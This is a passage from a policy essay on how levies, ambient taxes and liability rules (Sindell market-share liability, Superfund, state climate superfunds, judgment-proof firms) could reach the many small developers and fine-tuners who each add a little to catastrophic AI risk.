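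Smaller firms could also find audits cheap because of a flaw in the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits they can.

### Who can move the line?

The usual reply to Sacks is that regulators can raise a threshold as technology improves. JD Supra cites a projection that, if current trends continue, about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company may train several of these models, but if the threshold stayed fixed, a law meant for a handful of companies could end up covering dozens. Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any regulator could keep up. They cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require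 government approval for models with more than a billion parameters. Two years later, almost every serious developer had passed that threshold.

Lawmakers have tried to keep these definitions and thresholds up to date. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature. The EU's Act lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise any of them by regulation. The EPA had no such power when it wrote the Tailoring Rule. Anthropic's draft is less flexible, and Hashim calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

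But the Under Secretary could only raise the lines, although changes in technology can justify moving them either way. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to raise the line if many of the newcomers are harmless. Lowering it may make sense as better algorithms let a model below the line do what once took far more compute. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider both changes when setting each line at the level that best separates dangerous developers from the rest. If that level turned out to be below 10^26 FLOP, only Congress could lower the line.

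If better algorithms continue to have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, as estimated earlier, a model trained three years from now with just under 10^26 FLOP would be about as capable as one trained today with 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The bill would exempt the developer of the future model, even though 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP is more than Sacks's figure for the leading models of 2026. At the same pace, a model trained about five years from now with 10^25 FLOP would match those leading models.

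Whether that is a problem depends on what makes a model dangerous. Sacks titled his October post "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", and for some risks what matters is how a model compares with the frontier. A compute threshold that rises with the leading models makes sense for hacking, because defences can improve quickly. Defences against biological weapons improve much more slowly, so the threshold for that risk should stay fixed or fall.

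## Could a levy put a price on small contributions?

If every actor pays a levy for the harm it is expected to cause, nobody has to decide which contributions are small enough to exempt. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920.

Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm. If each kilogram of soot does $3 of damage, the tax is $3 a kilogram. A factory owner then removes every kilogram that costs less than $3 to remove, and pays the tax on the rest.

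A levy can charge a factory and a fireplace the same rate per unit of soot. Ten thousand householders then pay for all the soot from their fireplaces, and none of them gains anything by arguing that one chimney hardly matters. But this assumes that measuring the soot and collecting the money cost next to nothing. The European farm tax that De Cara and colleagues modelled lost money when it covered every farm, so a real levy may need to exempt contributors below some threshold.

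### Why a price can beat a limit

A regulator usually knows less than a lab does about the lab's cost of reducing risk. Suppose two labs each cause $5 million a year of expected harm, and each could halve its risk. Halving would cost one lab $1 million a year and the other $4 million, but the regulator can't tell which is which. If it orders both to halve their risk, they spend $5 million to avoid $5 million of harm, for no net gain. If it instead charges each lab for its expected harm, halving the risk cuts a lab's levy by $2.5 million. The lab with the lower cost halves its risk and the other pays the full levy, for a net gain of $1.5 million.

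Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, make the general case for taxing harm rather than limiting it. They point out that a limit is a crude tax, with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate above it. There is no reason to expect those rates to match the harm. A tax that does match the harm leads each firm to the right level of harm, whatever its costs turn out to be.

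Many economists had come to think that either a tax or a limit could be better, largely because of a 1974 paper by Martin Weitzman. Kaplow and Shavell trace that result to an assumption that the tax rate stays fixed while each extra unit does more harm than the last. They see no good reason for a government to fix the rate, since it can publish a schedule of rising rates, as it does for income tax. They also argue that uncertainty about the harm doesn't favour a limit, because the government can set the tax at the expected harm and firms will still use what they know about their own costs.

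A tax also lets the regulator estimate firms' costs from how much they cut at a given rate, and then adjust the rate. When firms simply comply with a limit, the regulator learns little about what it costs them.

Kaplow and Shavell leave out administrative costs and politics, which matter a lot when there are thousands of small payers. They also assume that the government can see how much of the harmful thing each firm produces. That is reasonable for sulphur dioxide, but nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

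### A tiny share and a large bill

A Pigouvian levy would charge each of the 2,000 actors in the earlier example $5 million a year, because each accounts for 0.05% of a risk that costs about $10 billion a year.

Few small actors could pay that. For Arcee, the thirty-person lab, the levy would come to a quarter of the cost of training Trinity Large each year. In about a decade, it would use up all the money the lab had raised. A hobbyist couldn't pay at all. So the levy would work much like a ban for anyone who can't reduce their risk cheaply. Some of them would probably carry on under another name or in another country.

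On Pigou's reasoning, an actor should close if its work is worth less than the harm it does. But a lab that gives away a model for summarising medical notes might produce $20 million a year of benefit to hospitals and earn nothing. If the model also did $5 million a year of harm, a levy equal to that harm would close the lab, and the world would lose $15 million a year on net. Pigou recognised that some activities also benefit outsiders, for example by spreading knowledge. If a government charges for the harms but pays nothing for the benefits, it will drive out too many people who publish their work for free.

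Any error in the risk estimate would also change the bill by the same factor. If two careful officials can differ by a factor of a hundred about an actor's risk, one might charge $500,000 and the other $50 million. An exemption line is less sensitive to such errors, because the actor may still fall on the correct side of it.

### What to charge for

A levy, like an exemption threshold, has to be based on something countable. Faivre and Cen advise choosing the closest measurable proxy for the harm, and one that the payer can reduce. For AI risk, a good test of any proxy is whether an actor pays less when it becomes safer.

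| Charge on | What lowers the bill | What safeguards do to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training less | Raise it slightly |
| Chips | Owning fewer | Nothing |
| Cloud spending | Renting less, or buying chips | Raise it slightly |
| Revenue | Earning less | Nothing directly |
| Model releases | Releasing fewer models | Nothing, unless the fee depends on safety tests |

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists several possible charges, including charges on FLOP, data-centre electricity and tokens sold to customers. Its purpose is to make AI more efficient. A FLOP charge might do that, but it would do less for safety. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes computing, so a lab that skipped this step would pay slightly less than one that did it well.

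A fine-tuner would also owe almost nothing under a compute charge. Suppose the government set the rate so that Arcee owed $5 million for training Trinity Large. The hobbyist's weekend of fine-tuning for crime fiction, on a model of that size, would use about one eight-millionth as much computing and incur a charge of about 60 cents. If the law also counted the computing used to train the original model, the hobbyist would owe the full $5 million, and so would a hospital that adapted the model to its own records. Faivre and Cen worry about a milder version of this, in which a tax on any training pushes companies towards off-the-shelf models and away from useful adaptation.

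Charges on chips or cloud spending would reach Lintasarta, the Indonesian firm that rents out chips. They would raise its prices for every customer, and the firm would save nothing by checking who its customers were. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on buying data-centre computing covers both the training and the use of models, but that large firms could avoid it by building their own data centres. Smaller firms would then be left paying it. A government could collect such a tax cheaply from a few suppliers, but the tax would still be poorly targeted.

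Revenue has the opposite weakness, because the people who release models for free have none. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) tries to fix the aim of a revenue tax by multiplying revenue by a safety score:

*T* = *R* × *M*

Here *R* is the revenue from an AI system and *M* is its degree of misalignment, from 0 if it fully serves what humanity wants to 1 if it doesn't serve it at all. A company with $100 million in revenue and a score of 0.2 would owe $20 million, and would save $10 million by halving the score. Of the charges considered here, this one passes the test most clearly if *M* can be measured, but nobody can yet do that reliably. A hobbyist with no revenue would also owe nothing, even with a score of 1.

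A fee for releasing a model is the levy closest to the act that matters for small contributors, and it could take effect before the weights are public. To reward safety, the fee would have to depend on test results, with a high fee for a model that helps with pathogens and little or no fee for one that doesn't. Faivre and Cen discuss a similar idea, tax exemptions for systems that do well on public benchmarks, and warn that firms may learn to pass the test while changing little else. Individuals could also easily dodge a release fee by uploading a model under a new account name.

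### The taxes on offer

The AI taxes American politicians have proposed are mostly about money and jobs. Faivre and Cen's July 2026 survey includes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with attention to data centres' energy use. Virginia's legislature has approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

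None of these would charge anyone for the chance of a catastrophe. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk as an externality, but they call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". They suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the dangers of large models, but concede that such a tax doesn't price any particular harm. It would also miss nearly every small contributor.

A much smaller levy could still help pay for oversight. For 2026, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. If each of the 2,000 imaginary actors paid $5,000 a year, a thousandth of the full Pigouvian charge, that would raise another $10 million before collection costs. Hardly anyone would change their behaviour to avoid a $5,000 fee, so any gain in safety would have to come from how the regulator spent the money.

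Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are easier on small firms than most AI rules are, because every firm already files returns and can hire an accountant. They also note that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while other laws often need a supermajority in practice. Both points favor a levy on companies like Arcee, but they matter much less for a hobbyist, who may live abroad and have no business to tax.

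### The first release and the fiftieth

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, so a carbon tax can charge everybody the same rate. AI risk isn't proportional to the number of models or the compute used, because the first model with a dangerous new ability can add far more risk than the ones that follow. A flat charge per model or per FLOP would therefore undercharge the first model and overcharge the rest.

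If 50 developers publish near-identical models that together add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. A levy based on marginal contribution in order of release would charge the first developer $10 billion and the other 49 nothing. Even the first developer's charge may be too high. If a rival was going to publish an equivalent model a month later anyway, the first developer only brought the danger forward by a month, which comes to about $830 million. To set the levy, the tax office would have to know what the rival would have done.

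Kaplow and Shavell's rising schedule doesn't solve this. When many small firms contribute to one total, they recommend charging each firm for the harm that one more unit would do at the current total, and adjusting the rate as the total changes. They assume that each extra unit does more harm than the last. In a footnote on tradeable pollution permits, they warn that without that assumption, step-by-step adjustment can settle at the wrong level. That would happen with the 50 models. Once all of them are out, one more does no harm, so the correct rate is zero and no developer has a reason to withdraw, even though the world would be much safer if all 50 did.

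A charge of $200 million per developer might work better if the government announced it before anyone had published. Each developer would then face a large bill for publishing, and perhaps none would publish. Imposing the same charge on a fifty-first developer after the others had published would only deprive people of a useful model.

The objection is weaker when quantity matters. Someone who runs hacking software on twice as many chips can attack roughly twice as many targets, so a charge on computing is at least somewhat related to the damage. The objection is strongest for biology, where a single published model might be enough to cause the harm.

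### A levy on Dutch manure

Even when harm is fairly proportional to quantity, a levy can fail because of the difficulty of measuring each small source. The Netherlands tried to charge its farmers for the nitrogen and phosphorus that leaked from their land into the groundwater. *The Dutch Approach to the Implementation of the Nitrate Directive* (Wright and Mallia, 2008) describes the scheme, called Minas, using official figures and seven interviews with people who ran it, studied it or farmed under it.

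Minas began in 1998 with the more intensive livestock farms and covered all farms from 2001. Farmers added up the nutrients that came onto the farm in feed, fertiliser and animals, then subtracted those that left in crops, milk, meat and manure. The government assumed the difference had escaped into the environment. It allowed a certain loss per hectare and taxed anything above that. In principle this was an excellent tax base, because farmers could lower their bills by wasting less, using whatever method suited their farm. Some dairy farmers saved money by using nutrients more carefully.

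It worked very badly for pig farms. Pig farms have a lot of manure and little land, about 5 hectares for a typical farm with 1,000 pigs, so the tax-free allowance was tiny. The tax depended on a small difference between two large numbers, neither of them accurate. One study found a random error of 16% in the measured phosphorus content of manure sampled while a truck was loading. When researchers sent identical manure to nine certified laboratories, the results varied by up to 26%.

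Suppose a farm ships out 2,000 kilograms of phosphorus a year and the samples read 5% too low. The farm's records would then show 100 kilograms as lost. At the 1998 rates, that might cost the farmer between €260 and €1,040. But the European Commission thought those rates were too low to change behaviour, and in 2002 the government raised the phosphorus levy to €20.60 a kilogram, about 50 times the price of the fertiliser. The same error would then cost about €2,000. Real errors could be much larger, and some pig farmers received unjustified bills of up to €70,000. Wright and Mallia estimate that around half of the country's pig producers were wrongly levied to some degree.

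Farmers refused to pay, went to court and exploited loopholes. The office that ran Minas received more than 11,000 objections and appeals in 2002. Its staff had grown from about 100 in 1996 to 678 in 2001, and it spent €52 million in 2002, four times the original estimate. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Netherlands had broken EU law, which required limits on how much manure farmers spread rather than a charge on what leaked out afterwards. The government replaced Minas in 2006. Wright and Mallia think it would have collapsed even without the ruling.

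The Dutch government had to choose between a levy rate too low to matter and one high enough to make measurement errors ruinous. A government setting an AI levy would face the same choice with far worse measurements.

### Charging everyone for the total

A regulator can sometimes measure a total without being able to measure each contributor's share. For example, an inspector can test a river for fertiliser even if nobody knows which farm it came from. *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, conference paper 1985, journal article 1988) proposes charging every farm according to the total. Economists call this an ambient tax (Karp).

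Let *x* be the total pollution in the river and *X* the target. Farm *i* pays

*T*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ(*x* − *X*) + *k*ᵢ if *x* is above *X*

*T*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ(*x* − *X*) if it isn't

The farm pays the rate *t*ᵢ on every kilogram above the target. Below the target, the formula gives a negative number, so the government pays the farm. The second part, *k*ᵢ, is a fixed penalty the farm owes whenever the river exceeds the target by any amount. A regulator can use either part or both.

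Suppose three farms share a river with a target of 100 kilograms of phosphorus a year. Each kilogram does $10 of damage, and this year the river carries 120. Under a levy of $10 per kilogram above the target, with no fixed penalty, each farm pays for the whole excess, which is 20 × $10, or $200. One farm could cut its runoff by 5 kilograms for $30. That would lower the total to 115 and the farm's own bill by $50, so it makes the cut. If the three farms instead split the $200 between them, the same cut would save that farm only about $17, less than the $30 it costs, so the farm would leave any cuts to its neighbours.

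The scheme removes the incentive to free-ride by charging each farm for the full effect of its actions, but the total payments no longer match the total damage or benefit. The three farms together pay $600 for $200 of excess damage. If they brought the river down to 90 kilograms, the government would owe them $300 for an improvement worth $100. Segerson suggests lowering *t*ᵢ and relying more on the fixed penalty. This avoids most of the payouts but makes the scheme harder to set up, because the regulator then needs to know how each farm's efforts change the chance of missing the target.

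Farms also pay for bad weather and each other's carelessness. That may be tolerable with three farms, but with 2,000, each farm's bill would depend almost entirely on what strangers did.

*Command-Control Versus Market Incentive Policies for Non-point Source Pollution* (Bao, 2022) cites five laboratory studies of group charges, published between 2002 and 2009, and concludes that such charges can generally reach a pollution target at the lowest cost. The theory assumes that polluters don't collude and that they understand how their own decisions affect the total. Both conditions are easier to arrange in a laboratory than among thousands of people who have never met. Bao also warns that a group can meet its target while some members do too little and others make up for them at unnecessary expense.

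### Phosphorus in the Everglades

Governments have rarely tried group charges, but Florida has come close. Phosphorus from a farming region south of Lake Okeechobee was damaging the Everglades, a vast wetland. In 1994 the Florida Legislature imposed a yearly tax on farmland in the region, which started at $24.89 an acre and rose in steps to $35, the rate from 2006 to 2013. Farmers could lower the tax as a group by reducing phosphorus. At the $35 rate, each percentage point by which the whole region exceeded a 25% cut took 65 cents an acre off the tax, though the tax could not fall below $24.89.

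*Compelling collective action* (Yoder, 2019) reports that phosphorus from the farms averaged 55% below its earlier level over 22 years. Most individual farms improved, so the reduction didn't come only from a few large ones. The South Florida Water Management District (2026) reported a 65% reduction for the year to April 2026. Some farms still did poorly, and nobody penalised them because the group as a whole complied. The farms' cuts also didn't finish the clean-up. Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says* found that none of the artificial wetlands that filter the water fully met the state's two-part standard.

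The group credit probably explains little of the fall in phosphorus. At 65 cents a point, a cut of about 41% was enough to bring the tax down to its minimum. Cuts averaged 55%, so farmers usually earned more credits than they could use, and the leftovers expired after 2013. Since then the tax has been a flat $25 an acre, with no reward for cleaner water, and phosphorus has stayed low. Farmers also had to adopt approved practices, such as using less fertiliser, to get a permit to farm. If the region missed its target three years running, the state could check each farm's runoff and punish the worst polluters.

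Bao finds that the credits led to meaningful reductions, and estimates from a simulation that a market incentive could have achieved the same result as the required practices at 20% lower cost. But farms could also earn credits for their individual performance, which Bao says makes the effect of the group credit difficult to isolate. The simulation is based on how farms responded to both kinds of credit.

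The region was also an unusually easy place to try this. Two companies farm more than two-thirds of the land and a cooperative manages nearly another quarter, so a few managers could reach an agreement covering most of it. Agreement would probably be harder for uncensored models, which have more than a thousand known producers.

### A running total for AI

Instruments in Florida's canals give a new reading every year, but there is no similar running measure for an AI catastrophe. In the example with 2,000 actors, about 99.0% of years would pass without a catastrophe. If every actor halved its risk, that would rise to 99.5%. A charge based on the number of catastrophes each year would therefore almost always be the same for a careful group as for a careless one.

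Segerson's fixed penalty requires no yearly measurement, since it could fall due after a catastrophe. But to give each of the 2,000 actors the right incentive, the penalty on each would have to equal the whole $1 trillion loss. None of them could pay that much, so it would deter them little more than a far smaller penalty would.

A regulator could instead count lesser incidents, such as AI-assisted hacks or frauds, and charge every developer when the number exceeds a target. This would work only if the incidents rose and fell with the risk of a catastrophe. That is plausible for hacking, where a serious attack on a hospital and a catastrophic one on a power grid may exploit the same weaknesses. It is much less plausible for biology, because a regulator could learn almost nothing about the chance that somebody makes a pathogen from a year with little fraud.

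Many AI incidents come to light only because a company discloses them, whereas a farmer can't hide phosphorus from an instrument in a public canal. If every disclosure raised everyone's bill, companies would disclose less, and the regulator would lose information it needs for other purposes. Incidents also increase as more people use AI, so a regulator would need to adjust for use, as Florida adjusts its phosphorus figures for rainfall. Use is hard to measure for models that run on private computers.

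Testing the models in circulation would avoid some of these problems. Every few months, an agency could download a random sample of popular open-weight models and record how many give real help with a dangerous task. Nobody would have to report anything, and the figure would change often enough to base a charge on. But it would still overstate the harm added by the fiftieth copy of a model, and the charge could be hard to collect. In Florida, an unpaid tax becomes a claim on the farmer's land, whereas many fine-tuners are known only by a username.

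## Can a lawsuit reach a contributor whose share is tiny?

Liability, unlike a levy, doesn't require anyone to estimate the harm in advance, because a court sets the damages after something has gone wrong. A lab that expects to pay for any disaster it causes still has a reason to be careful. But the victims have to find the people responsible, prove the case and collect the money, all of which is harder when there are many small contributors.

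### One disaster, five possible defendants

Suppose a large company publishes an open-weight model. A hobbyist removes its safeguards and posts the result, and someone else uploads a compressed copy that runs on cheaper hardware. A criminal downloads the copy, runs it on chips rented from a small provider and uses it to shut down a country's power grid for weeks.

The criminal is clearly liable but almost certainly can't pay. To win a negligence case against any of the other four, the victims must generally prove that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused the harm.

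Each defendant's liability depends largely on what it could have foreseen. Williams and colleagues think original developers are unlikely to be able to predict every risk from later modifications, which helps the company. But it could easily have predicted this risk, since more than a thousand people have published models without safeguards. Its better defence is that somebody else altered its product.

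A hobbyist who removed the safeguards on purpose would have a weak defense. One who removed them by accident, while fine-tuning on crime fiction, might avoid liability unless the victims can show that a careful person would have checked whether the safeguards still worked. The copyist only made the file smaller, and the chip provider sold an ordinary service. Courts rarely expect a business to investigate its customers without some warning sign, so the victims would look for one, such as a complaint the provider ignored.

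All four defendants would also blame the criminal. Courts have traditionally held that a deliberate crime can break the link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the harm, except where the crime was foreseeable or the defendant was responsible for the criminal. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court held that a soldier injured in a suicide bombing in Afghanistan could sue a military contractor, Fluor, in state court, according to E&E News' *Enviros say Supreme Court decision boosts states’ ‘climate superfunds’*. An Army investigation had faulted Fluor for failing to supervise the employee who built the bomb. The ruling probably doesn't help the blackout victims much, because a company that publishes weights can't supervise the strangers who download them the way an employer can supervise an employee.

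The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Like the marginal contribution described earlier, this test lets each defendant argue that the criminal would have found another model or rented other chips. Courts are wary of such excuses. A gunman who kills somebody is still liable even if a second gunman was waiting round the corner. It is less clear how courts would treat someone who supplied something freely available elsewhere.

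Governments could settle some of these questions by clarifying how tort law, which covers compensation for civil wrongs, applies to fine-tuners. Williams and colleagues list this option but warn that it may not be enough.

### What a 0.05% share costs in court

Now suppose the criminal used a model from one of 2,000 careless developers, all equally likely, and investigators can't tell which. The disaster cost $1 trillion. The victims normally have to show that a defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and each developer has only a 0.05% chance of being the source. All 2,000 therefore pay nothing, although one of them is responsible.

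The best-known attempt to solve this problem is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell which one had made her mother's pills.

Sindell relied mainly on *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and one shot hit him in the eye. The court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. Their liability was joint and several, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. The judges in *Sindell* wouldn't apply the same rule to a case with 200 possible makers, because only five were before them and the real one might well not be among the five.

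Under joint and several liability, a contributor with a 0.05% share could owe the entire $1 trillion. It could then try to recover $500 million from each of the others, but many of them would be bankrupt, abroad or known only by a username.

The judges also refused to treat the drug companies as a single group. People who act together, or who knowingly give substantial help to a wrongdoer, can share liability, but companies that only imitate each other's testing and marketing don't. By that reasoning, 2,000 labs wouldn't share liability just because they used the same training recipe. An earlier case about exploding blasting caps had allowed joint liability for an unsafe industry standard, but it involved six manufacturers, nearly the whole American industry. That court cautioned against applying the idea to an industry of "countless small producers", and people who modify AI models fit that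 description well.

The California judges then created market-share liability by four votes to three. If the victim sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each pays a fraction of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proves that it didn't make the pills that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

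Proportional liability is a broader idea, under which each defendant pays according to its share of the risk, however the court measures that. The rules would treat a developer with a 0.05% share very differently:

| Rule | What the developer pays |
|---|---|
| But-for causation, source unknown | Nothing |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $1 trillion |
| Proportional liability | $500 million |
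| Market-share liability | $500 million, if it also has 0.05% of the market |

Justice Richardson, who dissented in *Sindell*, objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. The majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had done. That answer is fairly convincing for a drug that injured hundreds or thousands of people, but less so for a single AI catastrophe, where 1,999 innocent developers would each owe $500 million and no later cases would bring their payments closer to the harm they caused.

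Proportional liability can still give developers the right incentive before any harm occurs. If 2,000 developers each have a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of causing the catastrophe, each has about a 1% chance per year of having to pay its $500 million share. Its expected liability is therefore $5 million a year, the same as the Pigouvian levy. A developer that halved its risk would save $2.5 million a year.

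But this works only if the court can measure each developer's risk. If it split the bill equally, a developer that halved its own risk would save only $1,250 a year, because the benefit would be shared among all 2,000 developers. Splitting the bill in proportion to downloads would have nearly the same effect, and would mainly reward developers for having fewer downloads. Market share was a reasonable measure for DES because every company's pills were equally dangerous, but AI models are not.

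Market-share liability fits copyists better, since compressed copies of one model are nearly identical. A plaintiff could also fairly easily sue the makers of a substantial share of the copies, because three accounts made about half of those in 10a Labs' count. The original uncensored models came from many more people. The *Sindell* majority never defined a substantial share, though it mentioned a suggestion of 75% to 80%.

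### Small parties at toxic waste sites

The US Superfund law of 1980 allows joint liability for hazardous waste, so a business that sent waste to a dump can be liable for cleaning up the whole site. Large polluters facing such bills had a reason to sue everyone else who had used the dump, including businesses that had sent a few drums.

The EPA didn't want to pursue the smallest contributors because working out and collecting such a party's share usually costs far more than the share itself (EPA 2013). Other polluters sued them anyway, so in 2002 Congress exempted anyone who had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid material containing hazardous substances. The exemption applies only to sites on the national priority list, and only if some of the party's waste dates from before April 2001. A polluter that sues an exempt party has to prove that the exemption doesn't apply,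 and pays the other side's legal costs if it fails.

These limits are low. At a dump that took in a million gallons, a 0.05% contributor sent 500 gallons and doesn't qualify. An earlier EPA policy also used a guideline of 0.002% of a site's total waste, and this contributor's share is 25 times that.

A party just above the limits may still get a settlement for zero dollars if another polluter sues or threatens to. Somewhat larger parties can settle early, usually for their share of the expected cost plus a premium in case the clean-up costs more. For example, a 0.05% share of a $30 million clean-up is $15,000, and a 50% premium brings it to $22,500. The government then promises not to sue again, and the settlement protects the party from other polluters' claims. In return, the party gives up its own claims against them.

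Two of the waste law's conditions would be useful in an AI law. A party can settle early only if its waste is minimal in both amount and toxicity, so a small quantity of something exceptionally poisonous doesn't qualify. A similar condition would cover a ten-person firm with a protein-design model, which today's AI laws miss. The government can also withdraw the exemption if the waste could add significantly to the cost "either individually or in the aggregate". The wording seems to let officials count other people's waste too, which would allow them to act when many tiny contributions add up to a large one.

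Early settlement would be much harder after an AI catastrophe than in a waste clean-up, where officials can estimate shares from shipping records and cancelled cheques. Even a large clean-up also costs far less than $1 trillion. If an AI catastrophe caused that much damage, even a 0.05% share would be $500 million before any premium.

### Charging only the largest emitters

New York and Vermont passed laws in 2024 that apply the Superfund idea to climate change but leave out small contributors. *Examining State Climate Superfund Legislation* (Calhoun, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) explains that both laws cover only companies that extracted or refined enough fossil fuel to account for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases. New York counts emissions from 2000 to 2024, and Vermont covers closer to 30 years. The companies are liable whether or not they were careless.

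Burning fossil fuels released roughly 800 billion tons of carbon dioxide worldwide from 2000 to 2024, so New York's cut-off is about 0.125% of that amount. A company responsible for 0.05% would owe nothing. The exemption doesn't reduce what the state collects, because the law fixes the total at $75 billion over 25 years and divides it among the covered companies in proportion to their emissions.

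This approach avoids thousands of small claims. In *State Climate Superfunds*, Rothschild (2026), who has advised officials in both states, defends it mainly on grounds of fairness, since taxpayers would otherwise pay for flood defences while the companies that profited most from fossil fuels paid nothing. But a bill for past emissions can't change them, so the laws are better at raising money than at preventing harm. An AI version would presumably charge the companies that release the most capable models, after the damage was done.

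New York's law is now blocked. On August 31, 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the law would in effect regulate greenhouse gases, which is a matter for the federal Clean Air Act, and that it interfered with foreign affairs (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). A second federal judge held the law invalid on September 23. *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law* (Jones, 2026) noted in November that these are trial-court decisions and the wider questions remain open.

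Vermont's case was still undecided in early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*. On October 5 the US Supreme Court heard a related case about whether local governments can sue fossil fuel producers. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reported no clear majority among the justices.

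The New York rulings don't depend on the billion-ton threshold, so they aren't evidence against charging only the largest contributors. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act can displace state law even though the EPA has withdrawn its finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous. If Congress passed a federal AI safety law, developers might similarly argue that it displaced state liability, even if federal officials barely enforced it.

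### When the defendant can't pay

Even under a perfectly designed rule, a court can't collect money that a defendant doesn't have. If each of the 2,000 developers had $50 million, about what Arcee had raised, together they could cover only a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. An actor whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause is called judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to make it careful.

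Suppose a firm spends *x* a year on care, which leaves it with a chance *p*(*x*) of causing harm *H*. The best level of care for society makes the total of *x* + *p*(*x*)*H* as small as possible. But a firm with assets *A*, where *A* is less than *H*, can't lose more than *A*, so it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*

Society gains from more care as long as another dollar spent on it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. The firm stops spending sooner, when another dollar would save it less than a dollar of expected payments, because *A* is smaller than *H*.

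With the figures used before, each developer starts with a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Suppose every $100,000 a year spent on care halves the remaining risk:

| Yearly spending on care | Expected harm | Expected payment by a firm with $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 million | $250 |
| $100,000 | $2.5 million | $125 |
| $500,000 | $156,250 | $8 |
| $600,000 | $78,125 | $4 |

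The best amount for the firm to spend, from society's point of view, is $500,000, since another $100,000 would prevent only about $78,000 of harm. But the first $100,000 saves the firm just $125, so if liability is its only concern, it spends nothing. It would need $40 billion in assets before spending the first $100,000 saved it money, and $640 billion before it spent the full $500,000. For a catastrophe this large, nearly every company is judgment-proof, and Arcee is little different from a hobbyist in this respect.

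Conscience, criminal law and reputation also give firms reasons to be careful. Reputation may not help much here because, as Kaplow notes, small firms tend to have less of it to lose. He adds that being judgment-proof gives them an unfair advantage over larger competitors that would have to pay damages.

That advantage gives large companies a reason to leave dangerous work to small ones. Kaplow cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, which found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous sectors subject to liability. One would expect this if businesses were trying to keep their assets out of reach of lawsuits, though it doesn't prove that accidents became more common. An AI company could do the same by giving its riskiest experiments to a small contractor with few assets.

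Economists usually treat this problem as an argument for safety regulation, which doesn't depend on the defendant's wealth. Kaplow finds it ironic that regulators often exempt small firms, which liability deters least.

### Making liability reach further

A government could require developers to insure themselves before they release a model, which would give the insurer a financial reason to check what the developer was doing. But $1 billion of cover would raise the expected payment in the example only from $250 to $5,000 a year. A developer that halved its risk would save the insurer $2,500, far less than the $100,000 that halving costs. Insurance works better for ordinary harms, where the possible loss is closer to the amount of cover.

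Courts or legislatures could also hold richer companies liable for the small actors they hire or supply. A large AI company would gain much less by moving experiments to a ten-person contractor if it stayed liable for what the contractor did. It could also write safety requirements into the contract and inspect the work.

Holding suppliers liable is more difficult. A chip provider such as Lintasarta might be no more able than its customers to pay for a catastrophe. A very large company that published the original model could pay much more, but it can't supervise everyone who downloads the weights. Faced with liability, it might not publish them, which would prevent some misuse but also deprive harmless fine-tuners of a good model.

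Another possibility is to charge developers for near misses, such as an attack on a power grid that fails only because an engineer notices it. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and each developer has a 1 in 200 chance of a near miss each year. If a near miss cost a developer its entire $50 million, its expected annual payment would rise from $250 to $250,000. If care reduced near misses by the same proportion as catastrophes, the first $100,000 of care would save the developer $125,000. The developer would take that first step but not the second, which would save only $62,500.

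Near misses usually cause no losses large enough to sue over, so a legislature would probably have to create a penalty for them. A court would also have to judge how close the event came to a catastrophe, and developers could dispute that for years. Firms would be tempted to hide near misses, as they would under a levy on incidents. A much lower penalty for firms that report promptly would reduce that temptation, but it would also remove some of the deterrence the penalty was meant to add.

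## Would pooling liability help?

A liability pool collects money from many actors and uses it to compensate the victims of any of them. Members can pay in advance, through a premium, or after an accident, through a charge on every member. Victims can then claim from the pool even if the member at fault can't pay or nobody can tell which member it was.

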